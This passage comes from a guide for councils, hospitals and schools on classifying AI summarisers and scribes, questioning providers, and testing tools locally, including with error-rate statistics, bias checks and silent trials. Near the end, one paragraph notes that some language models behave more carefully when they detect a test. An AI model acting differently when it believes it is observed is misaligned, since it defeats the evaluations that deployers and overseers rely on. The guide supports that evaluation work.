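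If the box answers diagnostic questions, the hospital can either ask the provider to block them or buy a tool certified to suggest diagnoses. Until then, the hospital should treat the box as a diagnostic device in its own rating and keep doctors from using it for diagnosis, even though the tool's legal class stays the same.

### How often tools go beyond note-taking

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), identified about 100 suppliers of AI scribes and examined the 12 most widely used products. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more investigation and two were unlikely to be devices. Many had started as transcription tools, and some suppliers may never have considered that the rules applied to them.

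Twelve popular products can't represent the whole market, and smaller companies may offer fewer extra functions or check them less carefully. Australian law also differs in detail from British law. Still, a hospital offered a well-known scribe should assume it does more than take notes until staff have checked the menus. The TGA has since moved from talking to suppliers to enforcement, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

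### Would broader rules slow useful tools?

Many people in the industry, and some regulators, worry more about classifying too many products as devices than too few. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 American guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it added conditions Congress had never written and held back innovative software. When the FDA replaced it, Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

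In *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), NHS England estimates that AI notetaking tools could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. At two minutes each, a doctor who sees 15 patients a day on 200 days a year would gain up to 100 hours a year. If every summariser needed a certificate, hospitals would lose some of that time while they waited, and small companies might not apply at all. Doctors might also paste their notes into an ordinary chatbot, which would be worse for patients than an uncertified summariser that the hospital has at least looked at.

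This is a strong argument for leaving transcription and plain summaries out of device law, but a much weaker one for leaving out suggested diagnoses, where a wrong answer can do the harm that certification exists to prevent. Most suppliers don't seem to want a complete exemption anyway. The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* reports that Australian software companies asked for clear guidance that wouldn't stifle innovation. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the British industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's guidance.

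In Australia, some tools that suggest diagnoses don't have to be on the official register if they analyse no data from other medical devices and show how they arrived at each recommendation. These criteria resemble the American ones, but the tools remain regulated devices, so their makers still have to meet the safety rules and answer to the regulator.

An exemption also leaves the hospital with more of the monitoring. The manufacturer of a medical device must by law monitor how it performs after sale, but this duty ends if the product no longer counts as a device. NHS England's clinical safety standards still apply, though the hospital may be the only one checking whether, for example, an AI scribe has started leaving out patients' allergies after an update.

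## Evidence to ask the provider for

To finish its classification, the council needs to know how often the summariser leaves out an important note, and the hospital needs to know whether the text box refuses diagnostic questions. The provider holds most of this information, but some of its answers will be much more useful than others, mainly because they are harder to fake.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake

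The table starts with the evidence that a careless provider could produce most easily. The last column shows what each kind of evidence can establish about the product when configured with one deployer's model version, settings and connected records.

| Evidence | How a careless provider could produce it | What it can establish about the configured product |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion, such as a badge | Write a sentence | What the provider has promised |
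| Policy document | Copy a template | What the company intends to do for all its products |
| Provider's own test results | Choose an easy test | How some version did on some cases |
| Raw results with the method | Drop or invent cases | How it did on cases like the deployer's, if the set-up was the same |
| Outside audit | Give the auditor a narrow task | What the auditor examined, in the version examined |
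| Test access | Supply a special demonstration version | How it handles the deployer's own cases, if the settings are the same |

Two councils that buy the same summariser can end up with different products because they configure it differently. One may connect it only to case notes, while the other also connects it to hospital letters full of abbreviations. An error rate measured at the first council is therefore weak evidence of the error rate at the second.

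Raw results are more useful than a summary figure because the buyer can do its own calculations with them. Suppose the summariser's provider reports that 98.5% of summaries had no serious omission. The case-by-case results show that the provider's staff checked 400 summaries and found six serious omissions, all in the 40 longest files. The rate for long files is then 15%, and many people who receive home care have long files. Because the test included so few long files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, but even 6% is four times the 1.5% that the provider's figure implies.

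A dishonest provider also takes a bigger risk by giving a specific answer than a vague one, because regulators can check specific claims, as they did with Workado and Pieces.

This order applies to evidence about performance and safety. For the legal class, a brochure can settle a question that no test could.

### The filter assessment and the EU database

The summariser's provider relies on the filter in Article 6(3), so its written assessment is the first document to request. The council has no right to read it and may not get a copy from the authorities either. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, market surveillance authorities must keep such documents confidential.

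The provider is free to share the assessment, though, and has less reason to withhold it than most documents. The assessment explains why a publicly advertised purpose passes a public legal test, so it is of little use to a competitor. If the provider still refuses, the council can ask it to name the filter condition it relies on and explain in a paragraph why the tool doesn't profile residents.

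The provider's entry in the public EU database is easier to get, and the European Commission encourages deployers to check it before they buy. In July 2026 the European Union removed two fields from the entry, so providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for classing the product as not high-risk or list the countries where they sell it. The entry must still include the provider's contact details, the product's name, its intended purpose, the filter condition and whether the product is still on the market.

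Lawmakers wanted to reduce costs without weakening protection. But leaving out a short summary of the assessment saves providers little, because they still have to write the full assessment. Customers lose the only part of the reasoning they could have read without asking for it.

The shorter entry is still useful. If it describes the summariser as a tool for preparing visits, but the brochure shows a social worker using it to set care hours, the council can quickly spot the contradiction. The council can also compare the filter condition with what the tool does. For example, a tool registered under condition (b), for improving completed work, shouldn't be writing its summary before the social worker has decided anything.

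A missing entry proves nothing before 2 December 2027, when Article 6, which requires providers to register exempt products, starts to apply to Annex III systems. After that date, it may mean that the provider forgot to register, or that it believes, like the study assistant's provider, that its product is outside Annex III. The school should therefore ask its provider to explain in writing why Annex III doesn't cover predicting a pupil's grade.

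### Documents about the underlying model

Annex XII of the AI Act lists the minimum information that a model's developer must give to companies building on the model, and test results aren't on the list. Article 53 mentions evaluation results only in the documentation that developers keep for authorities. A provider may therefore be telling the truth when it says the developer never gave it an error rate. The provider would then need to run its own tests before promising anything about accuracy.

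The maximum input size, one of the items in Annex XII, is particularly useful to the council. If someone's file is longer than the model can take in at once, the product has to split it or leave something out. The provider should know the limit and be able to explain what happens to the notes that don't fit. A summariser that drops the oldest notes without warning could leave out why a person first needed overnight care.

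The council has no right to this documentation, and Article 53 protects trade secrets, so the council will usually do better to ask the provider specific questions about the model than to request the documentation itself.

Developers also publish model cards and system cards, which anyone can read. A model card briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Both describe the developer's model or system, not the product that another company built with it. A model that rarely invents facts in the developer's tests may do so more often after the provider adds its own instructions and gives it years of badly typed notes.

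Model cards are most useful for their warnings, such as OpenAI's advice against high-stakes uses of Whisper. A buyer first needs to know which model and version the product uses. If the provider switches between several models, the buyer needs the documentation for each.

### Forms and safety files for particular sectors

A council can send the provider the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, the form that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, instead of writing all its questions from scratch. Because vendors often leave out performance results, the council should add questions that are harder to avoid, such as how many cases the provider tested, where they came from, and what counted as an error. A completed FactSheet is still only the provider's own statement, but the council can compare it with the contract and the brochure.

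The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health organisations and technology companies, has a model card that developers fill in for a particular health product. This card describes what a hospital is buying more closely than a general model card does. It covers intended use, known risks, uses the developer advises against and performance measures. If the note-taking tool's card lists diagnosis as an unsuitable use, the hospital can ask what stops the text box from answering diagnostic questions. The form is voluntary, and a well-completed card doesn't prove that anyone outside the company checked the answers.

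Hospitals in England can also ask for the hazard log and safety case that makers of health software produce under the NHS clinical safety standard DCB0129. The safety case is a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The maker appoints a clinician to oversee this work. The hospital then does its own analysis for its clinics under a second standard, DCB0160, which covers organisations that use the software.

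The hazard log is often the most revealing document in the file. The hospital can check it for hazards it already worries about, such as a missing allergy, an invented symptom or a doctor using the text box to get a diagnosis. If the log omits that use of the text box, the provider either hasn't thought of it or doesn't consider it a hazard. If the log includes it, the hospital should ask for evidence that the listed safeguard works, because user training is a weak safeguard when a doctor is busy and a patient's case is puzzling.

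In England, schools can use the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated in January 2026. Suppliers should state what their product is for, choosing from a list of educational uses, and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence". They should also assess the risks of every product and test new versions before release. If a company further up the supply chain, such as the model's developer, has to meet a standard, the supplier that works with the school is still responsible for making sure it does.

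The list of uses is a quick test of the study assistant's label. Its provider would readily choose "digital assistant", the category for tutors and chatbots. But "assessment and analytics" includes detailed analysis of pupils' performance, which the dashboard offers. The provider must either choose this category too, which makes it harder to argue that the product is only for revision, or explain why the dashboard doesn't belong in it.

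The Department for Education also expects suppliers of products for pupils to publish records of expert oversight and a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children's development. The school can ask for links to both. Products should normally give hints before full answers, and a teacher can check this in ten minutes by asking the product a few homework questions.

Suppliers usually declare for themselves that they meet these standards. Nine days after the January update, Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards, so the company probably understands them well, but it was assessing its own product. Such a table is better than a badge because a school can pick a row and ask for the test that supports it.

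### Audits and certificates

The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor was allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that readers need to know the auditor's access and methods to interpret an audit properly. It also cites earlier research that found recurring problems with audits' scope, independence, level of access, professionalism and public disclosure.

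To check for these problems, a buyer can ask which functions and version the auditor examined, who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the buyer can read the full report or only a short, favourable summary. The functions matter because an excellent audit of the study assistant's content filter, for example, could still be irrelevant to the predicted grades.

EU law is unlikely to produce an audit of the summariser. Even providers of high-risk systems for education or public benefits normally check their own conformity with the AI Act. If the provider accepted that its product was high-risk, it would have far more work to do, but no outside examiner would have to approve the result.

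Providers also advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to govern its AI. An outside certification body checks, for example, whether the company has a procedure for assessing risks and follows it. This audit doesn't certify the company's products. A certified company can still sell a summariser that misses one fall in ten, and can still put it in the wrong legal class.

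The certificate can still help the council find more specific evidence. Its stated scope may cover only part of the company, so the council should check that it includes the team behind the summariser. The council can then ask for the risk assessment that the company produced for this product under its own procedure. A company with a working management system should be able to find it within days.

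### Whether testing from the outside is enough

Most outside audits of the best-known models have relied on black-box access, which lets auditors enter questions and read the answers but not look inside the system. Casper and colleagues think this access is too limited for a rigorous audit.

A system can receive far more different inputs than anyone can test. Suppose one kind of file, which makes up 1 in 5,000, makes the summariser leave out everything after a certain date. An auditor who tests 300 randomly chosen files has only about a 6% chance of picking at least one of this kind. A council that produces 10,000 summaries a year would expect two such failures annually.

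Black-box auditors also can't examine a system's parts separately. If the hospital's text box won't suggest a diagnosis, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that blocks the word "diagnosis". If it comes from the filter, a doctor might get an answer by asking "what could this be?" A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the system to explain its answers doesn't solve the problem, because language models' explanations often don't match how they produced the answers.

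The paper recommends two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor study the model's internal workings and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, details of how customers use the system and the developer's internal test results. This information helps auditors choose better tests and trace faults to their causes.

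When Google lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. But Google has a point for most deployers. A school, for example, has nobody who could learn much from the source code of its study assistant.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. A system's answers are direct evidence of what it does, whereas documents may describe it inaccurately. An auditor can also collect answers without understanding how the system works inside. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The answers are good evidence about the council's product only if the test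 account uses the same model and settings.

How much access a deployer needs depends on what it wants to know. The council can estimate how often the summariser makes mistakes on ordinary files by testing it on a sample, which the next section describes. That test can't rule out a rare but serious fault. For that, the council needs to know what the provider tested, which failures the provider found and what it didn't test. Internal test results are probably the most valuable documents a provider can share, because they show the council where to focus its own small test.

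### A request list for the summariser

A short list is more likely to get answers than a questionnaire with 80 items. The answers in this table are invented.

| Request | Adequate answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the tool not high-risk? | The dated assessment, which relies on condition (d) and requires staff to read the relevant notes before deciding | "Our lawyers have confirmed full compliance." |
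| Which model does it use? | The name and version of the model, and the date of the last change | "We use a range of leading models." |
| What happens to very long files? | The limit in pages, how the tool splits longer files, and test results for them | "The tool handles files of any length." |
| How often does it leave out something serious? | 12 omissions in 600 summaries, with a definition of "serious" and the job of the people who checked | "Accuracy is above 99%." |
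| Can we see the results case by case? | A spreadsheet with personal details removed, or an appointment to view it | "That information is proprietary." |
| Has anyone outside the company examined it? | The full report, or a plain "no" | A picture of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Can we try it with our own settings? | A test account for a month, with the same model and settings that we would buy | A guided demonstration with the provider's sample files |

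An answer is adequate if the council can use it, even if it is bad news. Twelve serious omissions in 600 summaries is an adequate answer, though that 2% rate may be too high for decisions about overnight care. "We have never tested files longer than 200 pages" is also adequate, because the council then knows what it has to test itself.

The evasive answers may all be true. A salesperson may not know which model the product uses, and a small company may have no spreadsheet that it can safely share. The council should therefore ask again, in writing, and address the question to someone technical. It should keep the replies, because it can later write the important ones into the contract as promises.

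### When the provider refuses because of trade secrets

Providers have secrets that a competitor could use, such as source code, training methods and standing instructions refined over months. Test files may also contain other people's care records, which the provider can't share for privacy reasons. The council needs little of this. It mostly needs to know how many cases the provider tested, who checked them and what they counted as an error, and a rival probably couldn't copy the product from that.

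If a provider refuses to share evidence, it is useful to ask exactly what is secret and how the council could see the rest. A provider with a genuine concern can usually suggest a way to do this, such as a report with two pages blacked out. One that rejects every form of access is probably trying to keep more than its code secret, although its lawyers may just be very cautious.

Confidential inspection can solve part of the problem. Casper and colleagues describe several methods that let auditors examine a system without taking it away:

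- Auditors can run their tests through a remote connection, while the model stays on the company's servers.
- They can work at the company's offices under supervision, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.
- Contracts can bind them to secrecy, as they do in financial auditing, with rules against conflicts of interest.

In one version of remote access, auditors first practise on a mock model and mock data, then send their test to the company, which runs it on the real model and data. The council could do something similar without special technology. It would write down how it wants to count omissions and try the method on a few invented files. The provider would then apply the method to its confidential test cases and return only the totals, ideally with an independent person watching.

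The AI Act gives authorities much more access than it gives customers. According to Osborne Clarke, market surveillance authorities can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data where they need it for their work. They can demand source code only if they need it to check conformity and other methods have proved insufficient. Lawmakers evidently thought confidentiality rules could protect secrets during an inspection. But these powers cover high-risk systems, so a provider that has labelled its product not high-risk can expect less of this scrutiny unless an authority first questions the label.

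Even under a secrecy agreement, the provider can't show test results that it never produced, or documents that the model's developer never gave it. A public body may have to release papers under freedom-of-information law, so a provider may prefer to show them on a screen and leave no copy. The council can then check the evidence, but if a resident later challenges a cut in care, it may be unable to produce the results that persuaded it to trust the summary. It should at least write a dated note of what its staff saw, which version of the product the results covered and what the provider refused to show.

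## Testing the product before relying on it

In a local test, a deployer's staff run the product on their own cases and check the output before any decision depends on it. The council would run the summariser on its own case notes, with its own settings, and measure how often the summaries leave out something like a fall at night.

### Epic's sepsis model

One well-known local test in medicine was of an older statistical model, not a foundation model. Epic Systems, an American hospital software company, released the model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in the university's health system and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

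The researchers measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using the standard area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, and only about one in eight of these alerts was correct. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

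The gap came mainly from definitions. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking out patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals and patients. The council faces the same problem if the summariser's provider decides which omissions count as serious.

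Results also vary between hospitals. Outside tests of the model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with false alarms.

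### Designing the test

The council starts by listing the errors that could hurt somebody, such as leaving out a fall, naming the wrong medicine or inventing a diagnosis. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a form short enough to copy. Doctors at the University of California, Davis, used it to check an AI scribe's drafts for four kinds of error: statements from the visit that the tool recorded wrongly, omissions, inventions and bias. They then rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Attributing the doctor's remark about a side effect to the patient got a 1, for example, while a false statement that the patient had diabetes got a 4. Half the forms took 38 seconds or less to fill in.

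Omissions need the most attention because they are more common than inventions and staff can't spot them by reading only the summary. In the Davis test, 18% of the drafts left something out and 11.5% contained something made up. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences by Asgari and colleagues in which omissions (3.45%) were also more common than inventions (1.47%).

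The council then draws cases from its own work. It can take 200 files at random from last year's reviews and add a set of difficult ones, such as very long files, scanned letters and records in which two relatives share a name. The difficult files are better at exposing faults, but the council should count their results separately because only the random files give an error rate for ordinary work.

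The council should set the pass mark before it sees any results, because a team that likes the tool could otherwise find reasons to discount its errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows what can happen without a pass mark. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, gave every company seeking to sell AI scribes to doctors the same two simulated recordings. Of the 20 scribes it approved, nine made things up, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one recording.

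The test used two recordings, which are far too few to give an error rate, but it exposed mistakes in all 20 approved products. The scoring rules made those results almost irrelevant, because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, whereas a company's presence in Ontario counted for 159. There was no minimum for accuracy, so a scribe could score zero on it and still win approval.

Staff should judge the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. One social worker reads the full file and lists the facts a colleague would need, before seeing any summary. Another then checks two unlabelled summaries against the list, one written by the tool and one by a colleague. The human summary is there for comparison, because a social worker reading ten years of notes also misses things. If the tool leaves out a serious fact in 3% of cases and colleagues do so in 6%, rejecting the tool could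 make the service worse. It also helps if two people judge a few dozen of the same cases independently. If they often disagree, the council's definition of "serious" is too vague.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the tool makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance at 5%:

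(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is called a 95% upper bound because a tool with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing without an error. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients.

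After 200 summaries without a severe error, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1.5%, or 30 severe errors a year if the council produces 2,000 summaries annually. To support a claim of one error in 100,000, like the one Pieces advertised, somebody would have to check about 300,000 cases and find no errors, which would take one person well over a century if each check against a full file took an hour.

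If a product gets 1% of cases wrong, a test of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

Some statisticians use a stricter version. A University of York page sets the chance at 2.5% instead of 5%, which gives about 3.7/*n*, or 1.8% for 200 clean cases. Both versions assume that the test cases are a random sample of the work the tool will do, and that assumption matters more than the choice between them. For example, a test on 200 short, tidy files supports no conclusion about long ones.

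A pass mark of zero errors rejects many good tools, even though it looks safest. The table shows the effect of three pass marks on a test of 200 cases.

| Severe errors allowed | 95% upper bound if the tool just passes | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 37% | 0.2% |
| One | 2.4% | 74% | 2% |
| Two | 3.1% | 92% | 6% |

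If the council allows no errors in the test, it would reject a tool with a true error rate of 0.5% nearly two times out of three. If it allows one error, it will usually keep that tool and still reject almost every tool with an error rate of 3%. An error rate of 2.4% may be tolerable for preparing visits but not for withdrawing overnight care.

A small deployer often can't reach 200 cases. The school may have only 60 pupils in the year group it wants to place. It could let the study assistant predict their grades, hide the predictions from teachers and compare them with the end-of-year marks. Even if no prediction turned out to be badly wrong, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 5%, or three pupils in every year group. With so few cases, the school can't show that the predictions are safe enough to decide a pupil's group.

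Small tests are much better at exposing bad products than at showing that a product is reliable. A fault that affects one case in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 cases, which two teachers could check in an afternoon. The school should begin with a quick test and stop if it finds severe errors. If it finds none, it can use the predictions for minor purposes and give a written test to pupils near the boundary between two groups. Several schools could also combine their cases, but only if they use the same version with the same settings. Results from before and after an update can't be combined either, so the deployer has to decide how much to retest after each one.

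### Comparing groups

A tool can pass on average and still fail one group, but detecting this by comparing real groups takes many cases. If the summariser leaves out something important for 10% of men and 15% of women, the council needs about 680 files from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference may arise because the women's files are longer or more complicated.

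*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) avoided this problem by changing only the person's gender. Rickman selected descriptions of people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long, from the records of 3,046 older people receiving care from a London council. A language model then swapped the person's gender throughout each text, for example by changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith". A program compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and Rickman discarded pairs that didn't match. Rickman also removed texts for which the swap made no sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

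This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised every text at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Because the two versions of each text contained the same facts, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma described men's needs more directly than women's. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's described hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall. The woman's, based on an identical record, referred to "subsequent health complications". A social worker who read only the summaries might well give the man more hours of care.

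Invented facts explain little of the difference between the summaries about women and men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 diagnoses that weren't in the original text. Gemma had mostly left out details about women, so a council that tested only for invented diagnoses would have missed the problem.

Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the summarisers on sale in late 2026. The texts were also much shorter than a full care file. The method is still useful, and Rickman published the code. Rickman tried three automatic tools for measuring the tone of a text and dropped one because it scored the original texts differently when only the gender changed. A council that uses software to judge the summaries should first run the same check on that software.

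In a comment on the study, *Sex and gender in digital mental health* calls the choice of model "itself a clinical decision". The provider usually makes this decision, not the council.

Names can have a similar effect in schools. The American non-profit Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four AI assistants for teachers and rated their overall risk as moderate. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes one of its tests. The researchers asked Google's Gemini and MagicSchool for a plan to help a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They made the same request 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white pupils and 50 times with names they tend to associate with Black pupils, half of them girls' names and half boys'.

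The plans for pupils with Black-coded names were more punitive overall. In an example from Gemini, the plan for Annie recommended calm responses and consistent praise, while the plan for Kareem didn't mention praise. Many of the plans looked reasonable on their own, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers compared a large number of them. A teacher who asks for one plan for one pupil has nothing to compare it with. Education Week (2025) reports that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media finds such problems potentially more worrying than obvious ones because they are harder to catch.

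Google and MagicSchool said they couldn't reproduce the results, although Google switched off the shortcut that suggested such plans while it did more testing. The companies may have used different settings or a newer version, or the original difference may have been smaller than it looked. With 50 requests per group, a test reliably detects only large differences. If about half the plans mention praise, for example, the groups would have to differ by around 28 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Deployers should expect similar disputes with providers and keep every request, output, setting and date.

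In *AI Teacher Assistants*, Common Sense Media advises schools not to use these tools for behaviour plans, partly because a good plan draws on information from many sources over a long time. That advice would hold even if nobody had found bias in them.

The school can adapt the method to test the study assistant by writing answers for 50 imaginary pupils, then a second version of each with the same mathematics but the language mistakes of someone still learning English. Suppose the predicted grade falls in 15 pairs, rises in three and stays the same in 32. If language made no difference, falls and rises would be equally likely, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. The school would then have good evidence that the assistant lowers pupils' predicted maths grades because of their English.

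### Running the tool alongside normal work

Once the tool has passed tests on old files, the deployer can run it on current work without showing anyone the output. Hospitals call this shadow mode or a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS example. The software analysed chest X-rays while radiologists worked as usual without seeing its results, so its errors couldn't harm patients. The team compared the results afterwards and used them to choose the settings and prepare the hospital's safety case under DCB0160.

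The council could run the summariser on every care review for two months. Social workers would read the files and set the hours as they do now. Later, a colleague who doesn't know the outcome would set the hours from the one-page summary alone. If the two decisions differed by more than two hours a week in 12 of 80 cases, some of those differences would have arisen even if both social workers had read the full file. For comparison, another colleague would therefore decide a share of the cases from the full file. This test takes more staff time than counting omissions, but it measures whether the summary changes residents' care.

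*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers run and report silent trials in healthcare in widely different ways, and that no formal guidance exists. Before starting a silent trial, a deployer should therefore write down how long it will last, which cases it will include and what result would end it.

The deployer needs a supervised pilot to see what staff do with the output, because a silent trial can't show this. The Davis test is one of the best recent examples. For two months in 2024, 31 doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts and found that 19 (5.3%) contained an error with the potential for serious harm. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%.

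The pilot also had weaknesses that a hospital can avoid. The doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the organisers had asked for. They judged notes of their own consultations from memory, usually a few hours later, so they may have forgotten the same details that the scribe left out. A second doctor who checks the drafts against recordings would be a better judge.

The hospital also has to test the text box, because counting errors in the notes won't cover it. Staff could type in 60 diagnostic questions of the kind the doctors want to ask, in varied wording and with invented patients. One answer that names a likely disease is enough to show that the box can be used for diagnosis. Sixty refusals would be reassuring, but doctors would soon ask questions that the test didn't include, and the box might answer one of them.

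### Staff who stop checking

Many deployers count on staff to correct the tool's mistakes, so the test should cover the staff as well. In the Davis pilot, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged, according to editing data from the scribe's provider. The doctors who rated drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them, so leaving a note unchanged doesn't prove carelessness. But the amount of editing varied widely, with one doctor changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

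If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained a potentially serious error. About 40 of these would remain if doctors caught 90% of them, and about 160 if they caught 60%. The pilot didn't measure how many they caught. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes another roll-out that relied on doctors to audit their own notes, which finds only the errors they notice.

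A deployer can measure how well staff catch a tool's errors by planting some. The council could give social workers 20 invented files with summaries, five of which leave out a fall or an allergy, and count how many of the five omissions they report. It should run the test on a practice system so that no planted error can reach a real record, and repeat it after a few months, because people tend to check less carefully once a tool has been right many times in a row. If social workers find four of the five omissions in the first week and two in the third month, the council can no longer count on their review as a safeguard.

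### Products that do better in tests

The product in the test may not behave like the one staff will use. Supply Ontario let companies run the two recordings on their own premises and send in the notes. The companies had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario noted that they could have run the recordings several times or altered the output. The audit doesn't report that any company did so. Language models give different answers to the same request, so even without editing anything, a company could make its product look much better by running a recording ten times and sending in the best note.

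Test results can also differ from real use because some language models respond more carefully when they detect that a request looks like a test. This is probably a smaller worry for a tool that condenses case notes than for an agent that acts on its own, but a deployer can't rule it out from the outside. Invented files with names like "Test patient 1" make a test easy to detect. They also tend to be shorter and tidier than real files, so even a tool that can't detect a test would perform better on them.

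To reduce both problems, the deployer should run the tests itself through an ordinary staff account and repeat some cases several times. It can then compare the results with those of the silent trial. If the summariser makes severe errors in 1% of staged cases and 5% of current ones, the council should use the higher figure, whatever the reason for the gap.

### Personal data in test cases

Real records make the best test cases, but they contain some of the most sensitive information a council or hospital holds. Uploading 200 care files to a trial account shares that information before the council has decided whether to trust the provider. Replacing names with codes helps, but a file that describes a retired bus driver with Parkinson's disease and two daughters in Canada may still identify him. The coded files also remain personal data under European law for the council, because it can match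 the codes to names.

Rickman worked with coded records in a secure environment and, because of data-protection rules, couldn't use more powerful computers in the cloud. Partly for this reason, the study left out texts of more than 500 words, though councils most need to know about long files.

Invented records can partly replace real ones in testing. Rickman used language models to generate about 400 artificial case notes so that others could repeat the study without seeing anyone's file. These notes led to the same conclusions about Gemma and Llama 3 as the real ones. That is encouraging, but the comparison covered gender differences in short texts. Artificial notes are less likely to contain the abbreviations, contradictions and missing pages that make a real file hard to summarise.

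The council can therefore start by uploading invented files to any trial account, and reject a weak product without exposing anyone's records. Only a tool that passes should get real files, with names and other identifying details removed as far as possible. Before uploading them, the council needs a written agreement that the provider will use the files only for the test, won't train a model on them and will delete them afterwards. The school's task is easier because a teacher can invent a pupil's homework in a few minutes.

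## Setting and revising the deployer's own rating

Once the council has classified its use, questioned the provider and tested the summariser, the evidence may conflict. The tool might be exempt under the AI Act and come with good documentation, but omit something serious from 2% of its summaries. The council needs a single rating to determine who may use the tool, for which decisions and with what checks. Canada and the United States already have schemes in which the government body that uses a system sets its rating, regardless of how the provider has labelled the system.

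### Canada's questionnaire

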